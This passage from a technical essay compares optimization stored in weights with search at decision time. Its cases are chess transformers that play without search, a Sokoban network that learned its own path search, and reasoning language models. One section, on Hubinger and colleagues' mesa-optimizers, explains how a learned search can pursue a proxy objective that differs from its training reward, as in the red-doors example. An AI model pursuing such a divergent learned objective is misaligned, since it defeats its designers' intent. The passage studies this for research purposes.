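The program also used search in some winning positions. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, so the network's scores didn't distinguish quick wins from slow ones, and it sometimes switched between plans. When the top five moves all scored above 99%, and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's move.

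### Evidence against memorization

A network with 270 million weights can't store 15.3 billion labels one by one, but it could still depend on positions it had seen. The training data included 14.7% of the positions in the test games, mostly from the opening. It included only 1.33% of the puzzle positions, yet the network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, so it can't have memorized most of its puzzle answers.

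Performance fell in less familiar positions. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces before the game, the smallest network's Lichess rating dropped from 2054 to 1539.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, studied this with a new network of the same size, trained on ChessBench to predict the best move. They removed all training positions that only a pawn promotion could produce, such as those with three white queens. On ordinary test positions, the network always chose a legal move and matched Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time. On positions with extra pieces, 97% of its moves were legal and 30% matched Stockfish's first choice. On artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks, 90% were legal and 2% matched.

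These percentages partly depend on how many good moves a position offers. On puzzles with the unfamiliar piece combinations, which usually have only one good move, the network found the full solution 54.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% on ordinary puzzles. It had clearly learned something more general than a table of positions. But a search engine applies the rules directly to any legal position, while the quality of the network's moves depends more on how closely the position resembles its training data.

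### Spreading the engine time over moves

The labels took 15.3 billion × 0.05 seconds, or about 766 million seconds of search. If the network plays M moves over its lifetime and each move receives an equal share of that time, the share is

766,000,000 / M seconds

At one million moves, this comes to almost 13 minutes of search per move. It falls to 1.5 seconds, about the time the labelling engine takes on one position, at about 510 million moves. At 10 billion moves, it is less than a tenth of a second. If a player makes 40 moves in a typical game, 510 million moves is nearly 13 million games.

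The break-even point is about 530 million moves, roughly one for each position the engine labelled, because labelling all the moves in a position takes as long as using the engine to choose a move there.

This calculation covers only the labels, not the network's training. Training used 41 billion examples, counting repeats. If each took as much compute as three forward passes, as assumed earlier for AlphaGo Zero, training took the equivalent of about 123 billion passes, which is enough for the network to play 4 billion moves. Spread over 510 million moves, training adds to each move about eight times the compute the network uses to choose it. The calculation also leaves out the work behind Stockfish, whose own evaluation network learned from an earlier version of the engine, and the human games that supplied the positions.

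More importantly, the network plays worse than the search it is being compared with. A fair comparison would use a Stockfish search just strong enough to reach a rating of 2299, which would take less than 1.5 seconds per move, so the network would have to play more than 510 million moves before it saved any engine time.

More search time per label may not make the network stronger either. In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues raised the time per label from 50 to 500 milliseconds, and puzzle accuracy went from 84.0% to 83.3%. If the search behind the labels counted as the network's own effort, the second version would seem to use ten times as much, although it solved no more puzzles.

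### Leela's transformers

Leela's developers have built players that work without search and need much less compute per move. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a network with 243 million weights on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, searching 600 nodes per move. The new network reached 2347 Elo using a single pass per move, compared with 2299 on the same scale for Ruoss and colleagues' largest network.

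Their design represents each of the 64 squares separately and learns how every pair of squares is related, so it can link a bishop's square to the far end of its diagonal as easily as to a neighboring square. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that it uses 30 times less computation per move than the older network. Most of the reduction comes from needing only one pass to choose a move, instead of one for each legal move, which they count as 20. Each pass also takes fewer operations, 12.8 billion compared with about 21 billion.

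Making the games took far more compute than training the new network. With roughly 200 positions per game, the searches add up to about 60 trillion nodes. Training on about 15 billion positions took the equivalent of about 45 billion passes, under the same assumption as before. Monroe and Chalmers reused games from an earlier run, so counting only the compute used after they began training would leave out well over 99% of the computation behind the network.

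In one game, a single forward pass judged a position better than an enormous search. Leela, playing Stockfish from a losing position, built a fortress, an arrangement that the stronger side can't break through. In one pass, the network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and rated a draw as the most likely result. Stockfish searched 11 billion nodes and still evaluated the position as an easy win for itself, and it kept that evaluation for more than 100 moves. The example is hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

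### How strong search-free chess is now

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) improved the design by making attention between squares adapt to the position. Their network with 191 million weights reached a rating of 2374 in one pass. Evaluating the position after each legal move used about 20 times as much compute and raised the rating by 92 points, to 2466. A convolutional Leela network of nearly the same size used more compute in one pass but reached only 2096.

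On this scale, the best search-free result is 245 points below the engine that labelled ChessBench, although the two didn't play in the same tournament. Full engines are much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 computer-chess ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search, but these ratings are on a different scale. The new network also improved Leela's play with search by more than 100 points, and Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a knockout tournament.

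Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a Leela transformer for playing without search. They reasoned that imitating a search may not be the best training for this, since a search rates moves as if more search will follow. They had the network play against itself using a single pass per move and trained it on the results. The largest gain was about 17 Elo points (±8) over 2374, though choosing the best of many versions may have inflated it. Puzzle accuracy is a poor substitute for playing strength, since a version trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of them, up from 93.9%, but lost 258 Elo points in games.

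All these ratings depend on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the three networks from Ruoss and colleagues between 2403 and 2584 against Stockfish, with the 136-million-weight network ahead of the larger one. It also compares its own networks with ChessLFM, which gains about 310 points from a search that makes each move take 30 times as long. Two of the new networks, using a single pass per move, beat the version of ChessLFM that searches in direct play but had lower ratings against Stockfish.

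### Looking ahead inside a forward pass

A network that plays this well without an outside search could rely on features of the current position, such as an exposed king, or its layers could work out future moves during the forward pass. In the second case, training would have stored a way of looking ahead as well as judgments about positions, and some of the optimization would still happen at decision time.

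Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of look-ahead in a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. The network is a transformer that keeps separate internal values, or activations, for each square. From 900,000 puzzles, they selected 22,500 that this network solved and a much smaller one did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move.

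Their main method, activation patching, has four steps:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct first move.
2. Make a small change to the board that spoils that move, such as shifting one piece, and run the network again.
3. Repeat the original run, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed board.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

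In layer 10, replacing the activations for the third move's destination square (h4 in the example) reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the square changed on the board, doing the same for the most influential other square reduced the log-odds by only 0.55. This suggests that the network uses the third move when choosing the first.

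Jenner and colleagues also found a part of layer 12 that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting a single attention value there to zero cut the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input, to predict the third move's destination. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained the same way on a network with random weights.

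This is strong evidence that the network uses a future move in these puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that require look-ahead, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The researchers also followed only the best line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would.

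*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found similar but weaker signs for the fifth and seventh moves. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, which suggests that the network evaluates both lines. But the mechanism varied with the pattern of squares involved, and Cruz could not determine whether it was planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

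### Correct moves that the last layers override

The network may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the policy output to the activations after each layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. The resulting moves had an Elo rating of 1,117 after 12 layers and 2,268 after all 15. But in many puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the correct move and the final output did not.

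Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the look-ahead tests on them. They still found signs of look-ahead, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Most of the correct moves began a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move. Its later layers increasingly favored safe play. When the researchers altered the activations in one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It failed some puzzles it had previously solved, but its overall success rate on a general set rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

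When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so training on these positions would have favored the correct moves. The positions had probably never come up in training, so the network applied a preference for safety that works in most games. In 97% of the puzzles, its value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. This may help explain why Leela solves more puzzles by evaluating every legal move than by using the policy alone.

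In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a similar error in a newer Leela network. In one position with an immediate checkmate, the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. They traced the error to computations that gave too much weight to defense. They also found that the network processes its candidate moves largely in parallel.

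Longer tactics are harder for the network. The Leela transformer that Miłosz and colleagues started from solved 99.9% of checkmates in one move, 92.6% in three and 58.0% in five, counting only the winning player's moves. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which required every move in the sequence to be right. But the network also has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take more steps on a harder position, unlike a search, or a recurrent network that can run the same layers again.

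## A Sokoban player that learned to plan without being given a search algorithm

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network to solve Sokoban puzzles using only rewards, without giving it a search algorithm. Researchers later examined the network's internal values and found that it builds plans, extends them and abandons those that run into a wall. Training can therefore store a search procedure in the weights, as well as answers.

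### A game in which one push can lose the level

A Sokoban player walks around a grid with walls and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A box can also block another box's route.

Guez and colleagues used 10-by-10 levels with four boxes and four targets. They generated about 900,000 levels for training and two harder sets. The medium set contains levels that a small trained network failed ten times, and the hard set contains medium levels that a stronger network also failed ten times. A* search, a standard method for finding shortest solutions, can take from a few seconds to 15 minutes per level on one processor.

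### Three ticks for every move

The network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the square and its neighbors. Before each move, the network runs the three layers in sequence three times. Each pass through the three layers is called a tick. The numbers carry over to the next move, so the network can continue earlier work.

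The player earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Training made actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. This is model-free reinforcement learning, meaning that the designers provided no component for predicting how a move would change the board.

After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new ordinary levels. A large convolutional network without memory solved 96%, and a network with built-in simulation of future moves solved 84%. When trained on medium levels, the three-layer network solved 91.5% of them, and a version with nine different layers and one tick per move solved 94%.

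The nine-layer version also solved 80% of the hard levels in less than 48 minutes of evaluation. A tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94%, but took 10 hours.

### Extra ticks before the first move

Guez and colleagues then made trained networks stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of each level. This gave the networks more ticks of computation on the same board, and they solved about 5% more medium levels.

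In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network for 2 billion steps. Giving it six extra steps of computation, or 18 ticks, raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, though performance fell slightly beyond 16 steps. On levels that the network solved only with the six extra steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without them. In one such level, it blocked the second box's route while pushing the first. With the extra steps, it avoided this and solved the level.

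The network also gained extra ticks on its own by sometimes walking in a circle before touching any box, although each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Making it wait six steps before its first move eliminated about 75% of the circles that had begun in the first five steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. Those networks replaced many of their circling steps with waiting, which suggests that most of the circling was a way to gain time to compute.

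The penalty for each step therefore worked somewhat like a penalty on thinking, and the network sometimes incurred it. *Pacing Outside the Box*, the researchers' summary of this work, notes that acting too early may also be reasonable under such a penalty, because solving fewer levels more quickly can earn a higher total reward.

### Finding the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a similar network to predict the direction from which the player will next enter each square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each probe chose among the four directions and "never". It received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for the square, but did far better than a probe that received the board itself. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed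 connected routes from boxes to targets.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route, in which the network normally took the short one. They adjusted its internal values to represent "never" along the short route and a step onto the long one. They counted an attempt as a success if the network solved the level by the long route.

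| Route altered | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random changes of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The network therefore acts on the plan that the probes read. The plan also became more accurate over 15 extra ticks. In snapshots from early training, networks began to benefit reliably from extra ticks only once the probes could read their plans well.

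Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test on the hard levels. Their probe for box movements was right more than 90% of the time even 50 steps ahead. Altering a box's planned direction changed its actual direction in 49% of cases on average. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction and excluded pushes that would obviously lose the level. For the player's own movements, the rates were only 7% and 21%. Bush and colleagues probably got different results because their levels gave the player a choice of routes to walk without pushing anything. In ordinary play, the box routes mostly determine where the player has to go.

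### The search that training produced

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the network's plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers. The values in 59 of them trace future paths. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which a box will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Doing the same to 37 of the 59, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3%.

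From the weights that connect the channels, they worked out most of the procedure:

1. The network starts short path segments at the boxes and at the targets.
2. It extends them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights favor straight lines, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it.
3. A segment that reaches a wall picks up negative values there. These spread back along the segment and erase it, which lets another path grow.
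4. Where two directions compete on a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.
5. Once a path connects a box to a target, other channels pick out the player's next move.

Bush and colleagues had inferred much the same method by watching the network's plans form. They described it as resembling parallelized bidirectional search, because the network extends several paths at once from both ends. The weights also encode where a box ends up after each push, so the network learned part of a model of the game from rewards alone.

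Experiments support individual steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at a wall positive, the network planned a path through the wall. When they removed the connections between two competing directions, both paths stayed active. Four more networks trained from different random weights had the same main structures.

The account doesn't yet explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small, apparently irrelevant change to a level can alter the plan. It also covers only one kind of network in one game.

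### Learned search and its objective

Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a mesa-optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't meet this definition because its designer, rather than the cap itself, searched for a way to do that.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by the network's behavior, checking whether it coped with new levels, learned from little data and benefited from extra time. A commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box* pointed out that the network could benefit from extra time without searching, because the added computation could make it act like a deeper network that extracts more complex features from the board.

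Early evidence from inside the network was mixed. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network did not generate several plans and choose the best. They couldn't find a separate value for each plan, and the levels that needed more thinking time were not clearly the ones where A* had to examine more positions. In 2025, after tracing the weights, they concluded that the network is a mesa-optimizer. The backtracking and the competition between paths answer much of the commenter's objection.

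The network fits the part of the definition about an objective less well. Strong activations mark the paths the network will choose, so they work somewhat like scores, but they don't measure reward. The training reward includes a penalty for every step, while the activations don't reflect a path's length. The network normally chooses short paths because they connect first.

Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly finished paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer path when both had two squares left to complete, but the shorter one when the longer path had three left. Its criterion therefore differs from the reward it was trained on, although this does little harm in ordinary levels.

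Hubinger and colleagues worry about larger differences of this kind. In their example, an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red objects, and it would behave the same way in training in either case. If the doors were blue and other objects were red, an agent that had learned to look for red objects would search competently for those objects instead of the doors.

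*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a small network that finds the path between two points in a maze by eliminating dead ends. The post calls the network technically a learned optimizer, but says its range of possible goals is too narrow for researchers to learn much from it about more capable optimizers.

### Search that a compute count cannot identify

Taufeeque and colleagues' network does the same amount of arithmetic at every tick, whatever its weights are. After 10 million training steps, the competing directions in the network didn't yet suppress each other, but by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the full training run, they did. The number of layers and the compute per move stayed the same throughout, so measuring them would not have revealed that the network had acquired this part of its search procedure.

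A network can also form a plan without repeated ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues could read future box movements from a convolutional network with no memory between moves. It rebuilt its plan from scratch at every move, improving it over the early and middle layers. The signs of look-ahead in chess transformers also come from a single forward pass.

A single forward pass can therefore include both stored and live optimization. In the Sokoban network, the weights store the preference for straight paths and the rules for extending them, while the network works out the path for a particular level as it runs. Distinguishing the two requires experiments on the network's internal values, and even then there is no obvious way to measure how much each contributes, because a live search needs fewer ticks when it uses better stored preferences.

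Memory makes it even harder to assign compute to single moves. If the network works out a route while walking in a circle at the start, it may follow that route for the next 30 moves. Each move takes three ticks, but much of the optimization behind the later moves happened before the first push. This kind of memory seems useful. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared agents with and without it at roughly equal compute, and those with memory did better in every setting. *Looped Actor* (2026) lets the number of internal repetitions vary with the situation, so a compute count can at least show which decisions took more processing.

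### When training should produce a search procedure

The model that Hubinger and colleagues proposed for dividing optimization, measured in bits, between training and the trained network has four quantities:

- N is the number of different situations, each of which requires a completely different policy.
- P is the total number of bits that training supplies, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
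- x is the number of bits that the learned algorithm supplies by searching in each situation.
- f(x) is the number of bits that training must use to produce an algorithm capable of x bits of search.

Training has P − f(x) bits left for preparing answers and has to spread them over all N situations. The learned algorithm can apply all x bits to whichever situation comes up. The total for each situation is therefore

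(P − f(x)) / N + x

The model assumes that training finds the x with the highest total, with f(x) no larger than P.

For example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 50x. Each bit of search ability then takes 50 bits of training, so x can be at most 20. The total becomes

1,000/N + x × (1 − 50/N)

The bracket is negative with fewer than 50 situations, where the best choice is no search, and positive with more than 50, where the best choice is as much search as possible.

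| Number of situations | Bits per situation, stored answers only (x = 0) | Even split (x = 10) | Search only (x = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.5 | 20 |

Stored answers become weaker as the number of situations (N) grows, but a search procedure provides 20 bits of optimization in each one. In general, another bit of search is worth learning if it takes fewer than N bits of training.

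The all-or-nothing result depends on every bit of search requiring the same amount of training. Suppose instead that each bit requires more than the last, with f(x) = 2.5x². For 50 situations, the best x is 10. Producing the search procedure takes 250 bits, and the other 750 give each situation 15 bits of stored optimization. Together with the 10 bits from search, each situation gets 25. A mixture therefore beats either extreme, which is closer to what researchers found in the Sokoban network.

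### How the model fits the Sokoban results

Sokoban has an enormous number of possible levels, so the model predicts that a network trained on it will learn to search, and this network did. Its performance on new levels also fits. When Guez and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller network with one layer and one tick. If the larger network had relied on a separate stored answer for each training level, it would have failed on most new ones.

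However, the model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, and Sokoban levels have a lot in common. A learned preference for straight paths, or for keeping boxes out of corners, helps in many levels. The formula has no term for such shared knowledge, although good performance on new levels could come from it as well as from search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, because there are several ways to divide an environment into situations.

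The results for small training sets contradict the model more directly. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on more. The model predicts the opposite, because with fewer levels, each should receive more of the optimization from training. Guez and colleagues think a larger set helps because it includes easier levels, which let the network learn gradually. In the model, the amount of useful optimization from training is fixed, but here it depended on the variety of levels.

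The amount of training needed to learn to search, f(x), is hard to determine because the training bits used to build the search can't be cleanly separated from those used to tune the policy. The competition between paths appeared within 19 million steps, which suggests that the basic procedure required little training. But the success rate on medium levels rose from 47.9% after 100 million steps to 76.6% after 2 billion. Some of that gain may have come from better stored preferences. The benefit of extra thinking time slowly declined on medium levels after about 200 million steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network had learned better rules for when to think. The connections that extend and select paths are also part of the search, and they found that the selection connections kept growing stronger.

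The model also assumes that learning to search is about equally hard in any environment. This network's search, however, was adapted to the size of its training boards. With a modified output stage, it could play on larger boards, and it solved a simple zigzag level at sizes up to 15 by 15. On bigger versions, the path signal faded before it reached the other end. Multiplying the weights that maintain the path by 1.2 let the network solve versions up to 25 by 25. The procedure for extending a path was general, but training had made the signal strong enough only for short distances.

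x can still change after training. The same weights solve more levels with 18 extra ticks, so the amount of search depends on decision-time compute as well as on training. Hubinger and colleagues note only that available compute sets an upper limit on x.

Testing the model directly would require training identical networks on different numbers of levels and then checking each one for a search procedure. Guez and colleagues varied the number of levels but measured only success rates, and the later studies examined networks trained on the large set. These results therefore can't show whether a network trained on few enough levels would store its answers instead of learning to search.

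## Language models that reason in text or answer at once

The Sokoban network could solve more levels with extra ticks before its first move. A language model gets extra steps by writing text one token at a time, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next forward pass. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

### Written reasoning as computation

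Generating T tokens takes T forward passes, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning add 1,000 passes to a decision. In each pass, every weight in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A rough estimate of the compute for a written answer is therefore

2 × weights in use × tokens written

Reading the question adds a similar amount of computation per input token. The estimate is too low for very long texts, where attention accounts for a larger share.

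*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, at about 74 billion operations. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, or about 650 trillion operations, and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that typically answers without extended reasoning, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

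R1 also adjusts its compute to the question, which the chess transformers that play without search can't do. It used fewer than 100 tokens for questions like 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 for the simpler competition problems, and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

Extra tokens at decision time help some models much more than others, depending on how the models were trained. When DeepSeek-AI had GPT-4o answer each problem from AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 scored 79.8% with a single attempt. According to DeepSeek-AI, GPT-4o gained little because separate attempts can't build on one another and it rarely backtracks or corrects itself within an attempt.

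### Reinforcement learning on successful reasoning

DeepSeek-AI first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a language model that had learned to predict text. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required format, but didn't judge the reasoning. Training then made each solution more or less likely according to its advantage:

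(reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose a correct solution earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one solution is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect on the weights.

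R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each, and generated about 5.3 million solutions in total. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions became steadily longer, although the reward didn't depend on length, and they increasingly included checks and alternative approaches.

The weights now store a better way of using written steps, much as the Sokoban network's weights store a way of extending paths. The model makes better decisions, but each one takes more compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, probably its base model. When their answers were the same length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its improvement came from reasoning about 30 times as long.

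Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models. The compute used for each decision, however, could rise thirtyfold. A little more training made much more search worthwhile in these models, whereas in the earlier cases more training usually reduced the search needed for a decision.

The starting model also contained stored optimization of uncertain origin. DeepSeek-AI found that some web pages in the model's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The model may have learned from those answers, and DeepSeek's own training compute doesn't include the work that went into them.

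### Learning from a stronger model's reasoning

DeepSeek-AI then used R1 to produce 800,000 examples and trained smaller models to imitate them. The smaller models had no reinforcement learning. For comparison, it also trained a model with 32 billion weights directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

| Model | AIME 2024 score, single attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% |
| 1.5 billion weights, trained on R1's examples | 28.9% |
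| 32 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| 32 billion weights, trained on R1's examples | 72.6% |
| R1 | 79.8% |

The 32-billion-weight student evidently benefited more from the larger model's search for good ways to reason than from a search of its own. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compared such a student's solutions with those of a model trained by reinforcement learning. The student more often tried something, returned to an earlier step or expressed uncertainty. The two models used similar amounts of mathematical vocabulary, which suggests that the student had mainly learned a more flexible way of working through a problem, though word counts are only indirect evidence of this.

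The student still has to reason in writing, so its decisions take less compute only to the extent that it is smaller or writes less. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the students are dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The smallest needs about 3 billion operations per token, compared with R1's 74 billion. The one with 32 billion weights needs about 64 billion, only 14% less than R1.

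Training on a narrower set of tasks can also shorten the reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion weights on 12 types of task. It reasoned in roughly 1,000 characters, while Qwen3-32B, a general model with 32 billion weights, used more than 10,000. Their overall accuracy was similar, although the smaller model did worse on some tasks. Because Qwen3-32B is larger and reasoned at greater length, it used roughly 45 times as much compute per answer.

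### Learning the answers without the reasoning

A model can also learn to give the answer that its reasoning would have reached, without writing the reasoning. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, borrowed their terms from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. Their teacher and student were the same model, Llama-2-70B-chat. For tasks with short answers, the method works as follows:

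1. The model answers a set of questions by a slow method that produces intermediate text, such as rewriting each question more clearly before answering it.
2. It repeats this several times for each question. The researchers keep the majority answer, or drop the question if there is none.
3. They discard the intermediate text.
4. They train the model to give the remaining answers directly.

A variant of step 2 changed the input in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as reordering multiple-choice options, and kept only answers that stayed the same.

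The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets. The first task is to join the last letters of several words. The second is to track whether a coin is still heads up after each of several people flips it or leaves it alone. The third is to answer trivia questions that come with a misleading opinion.

| Task | Direct answer before training | Slow method | Direct answer after training |
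|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 30.0% (27) | 44.5% (42) | 98.0% (26) |
| Coin flips | 56.1% (62) | 77.2% (112) | 75.7% (50) |
| Trivia | 51.6% (165) | 76.0% (147) | 81.3% (56) |

The decisions became better and took less compute. But stored reasoning explains only part of the 98% accuracy on last letters. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, selected with the same filter, accuracy still rose to 69.5%, so more than half of the gain could come from selecting consistent answers and practicing the task. Training on the slow method's answers without the filter gave 87.5%.

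Token counts give a rough estimate of how many questions the trained model must answer before it saves as many tokens as were used to generate its training data. Running the slow method eight times on each of the 200 last-letters training questions took about 66,000 tokens. The trained model saves 16 tokens per question, so it recovers these after about 4,150 questions. The coin-flip task had 20,000 training questions. If the slow method was also run eight times on each of them, the break-even point is about 290,000 questions. Neither estimate includes the compute used to adjust the weights.

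The method failed on complex mathematics that required a chain of thought. Tests by Xu and colleagues suggest why. On parity, the odd-or-even counting task from Graves's tests, models that answered directly did little better than chance. The researchers then trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's internal values while it counted in writing. The probes were right about half the time until the model had counted the last digit, then more than 90% of the time. The model had not computed the answer in advance, so it was using the written steps to reach it.

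The coin-flip task is also a parity problem, since only an odd number of flips changes the result. But the example Yu and colleagues give involves only two people. One forward pass may have enough layers for a few flips but not for a long list.

Other questions don't need the written steps. Xu and colleagues used signals from early in the reasoning to let Qwen3-32B skip its chain of thought up to 16.2% of the time, with almost no loss of accuracy. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) describes training a student model on a mixture of examples, some with a teacher model's full reasoning and others with only its final answer. Users can then prompt the student for either kind of response, or let it adapt to the difficulty of the question.

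### How much a model can do without written reasoning

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured how hard a question a model can answer without a chain of thought (CoT). They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Prompts and output-format restrictions kept the models from writing any reasoning before answering.

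For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that relates its success rate to the time t that a person typically needs for a question. The curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how quickly the probability of success falls as questions get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which that probability is one half. If h is 3 minutes and b is 1, the model answers 75% of one-minute questions correctly and 20% of twelve-minute questions. A model with a three-minute horizon can therefore still fail questions that take a person less than three minutes.

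GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Horizons have doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days), which is about fourfold growth over two years. Earlier work on software tasks, in which models could reason in writing, found a doubling time of 182 days, or sixteenfold growth over two years. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the improvement since then has come from written reasoning.

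Some benchmarks came with measured human times, and the researchers ran small trials for others, but they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The doubling time was roughly the same when they included only questions with measured times. The benchmarks also contain some questions of factual recall, so the horizon partly measures knowledge. On the other hand, models trained to reason in writing may perform below their ability when forced to answer at once, so Ward and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound.

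### The reasoning-token horizon

Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty in tokens. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and they counted the reasoning tokens in its shortest successful attempt. For example, if it succeeded with 400, 900 and 2,000 tokens and failed five times, the question counted as needing 400. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved.

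Fitting the same type of curve to these numbers gives the reasoning-token horizon, which is about 1,500 tokens for GPT-5.5. This means that GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question at once when o3-mini needs about 1,500 tokens of reasoning for it. This horizon has doubled about every 437 days (341 to 571).

The horizon is measured in tokens, which are a unit of decision-time compute, unlike minutes of human work. It therefore comes close to measuring replaced search, the compute that a reference system would need at decision time to do equally well without the training. But the two models don't perform equally well, since GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time at its horizon, while o3-mini has solved every question in the set at least once in eight attempts. Using o3-mini's shortest success also gives a lower figure than its typical reasoning would.

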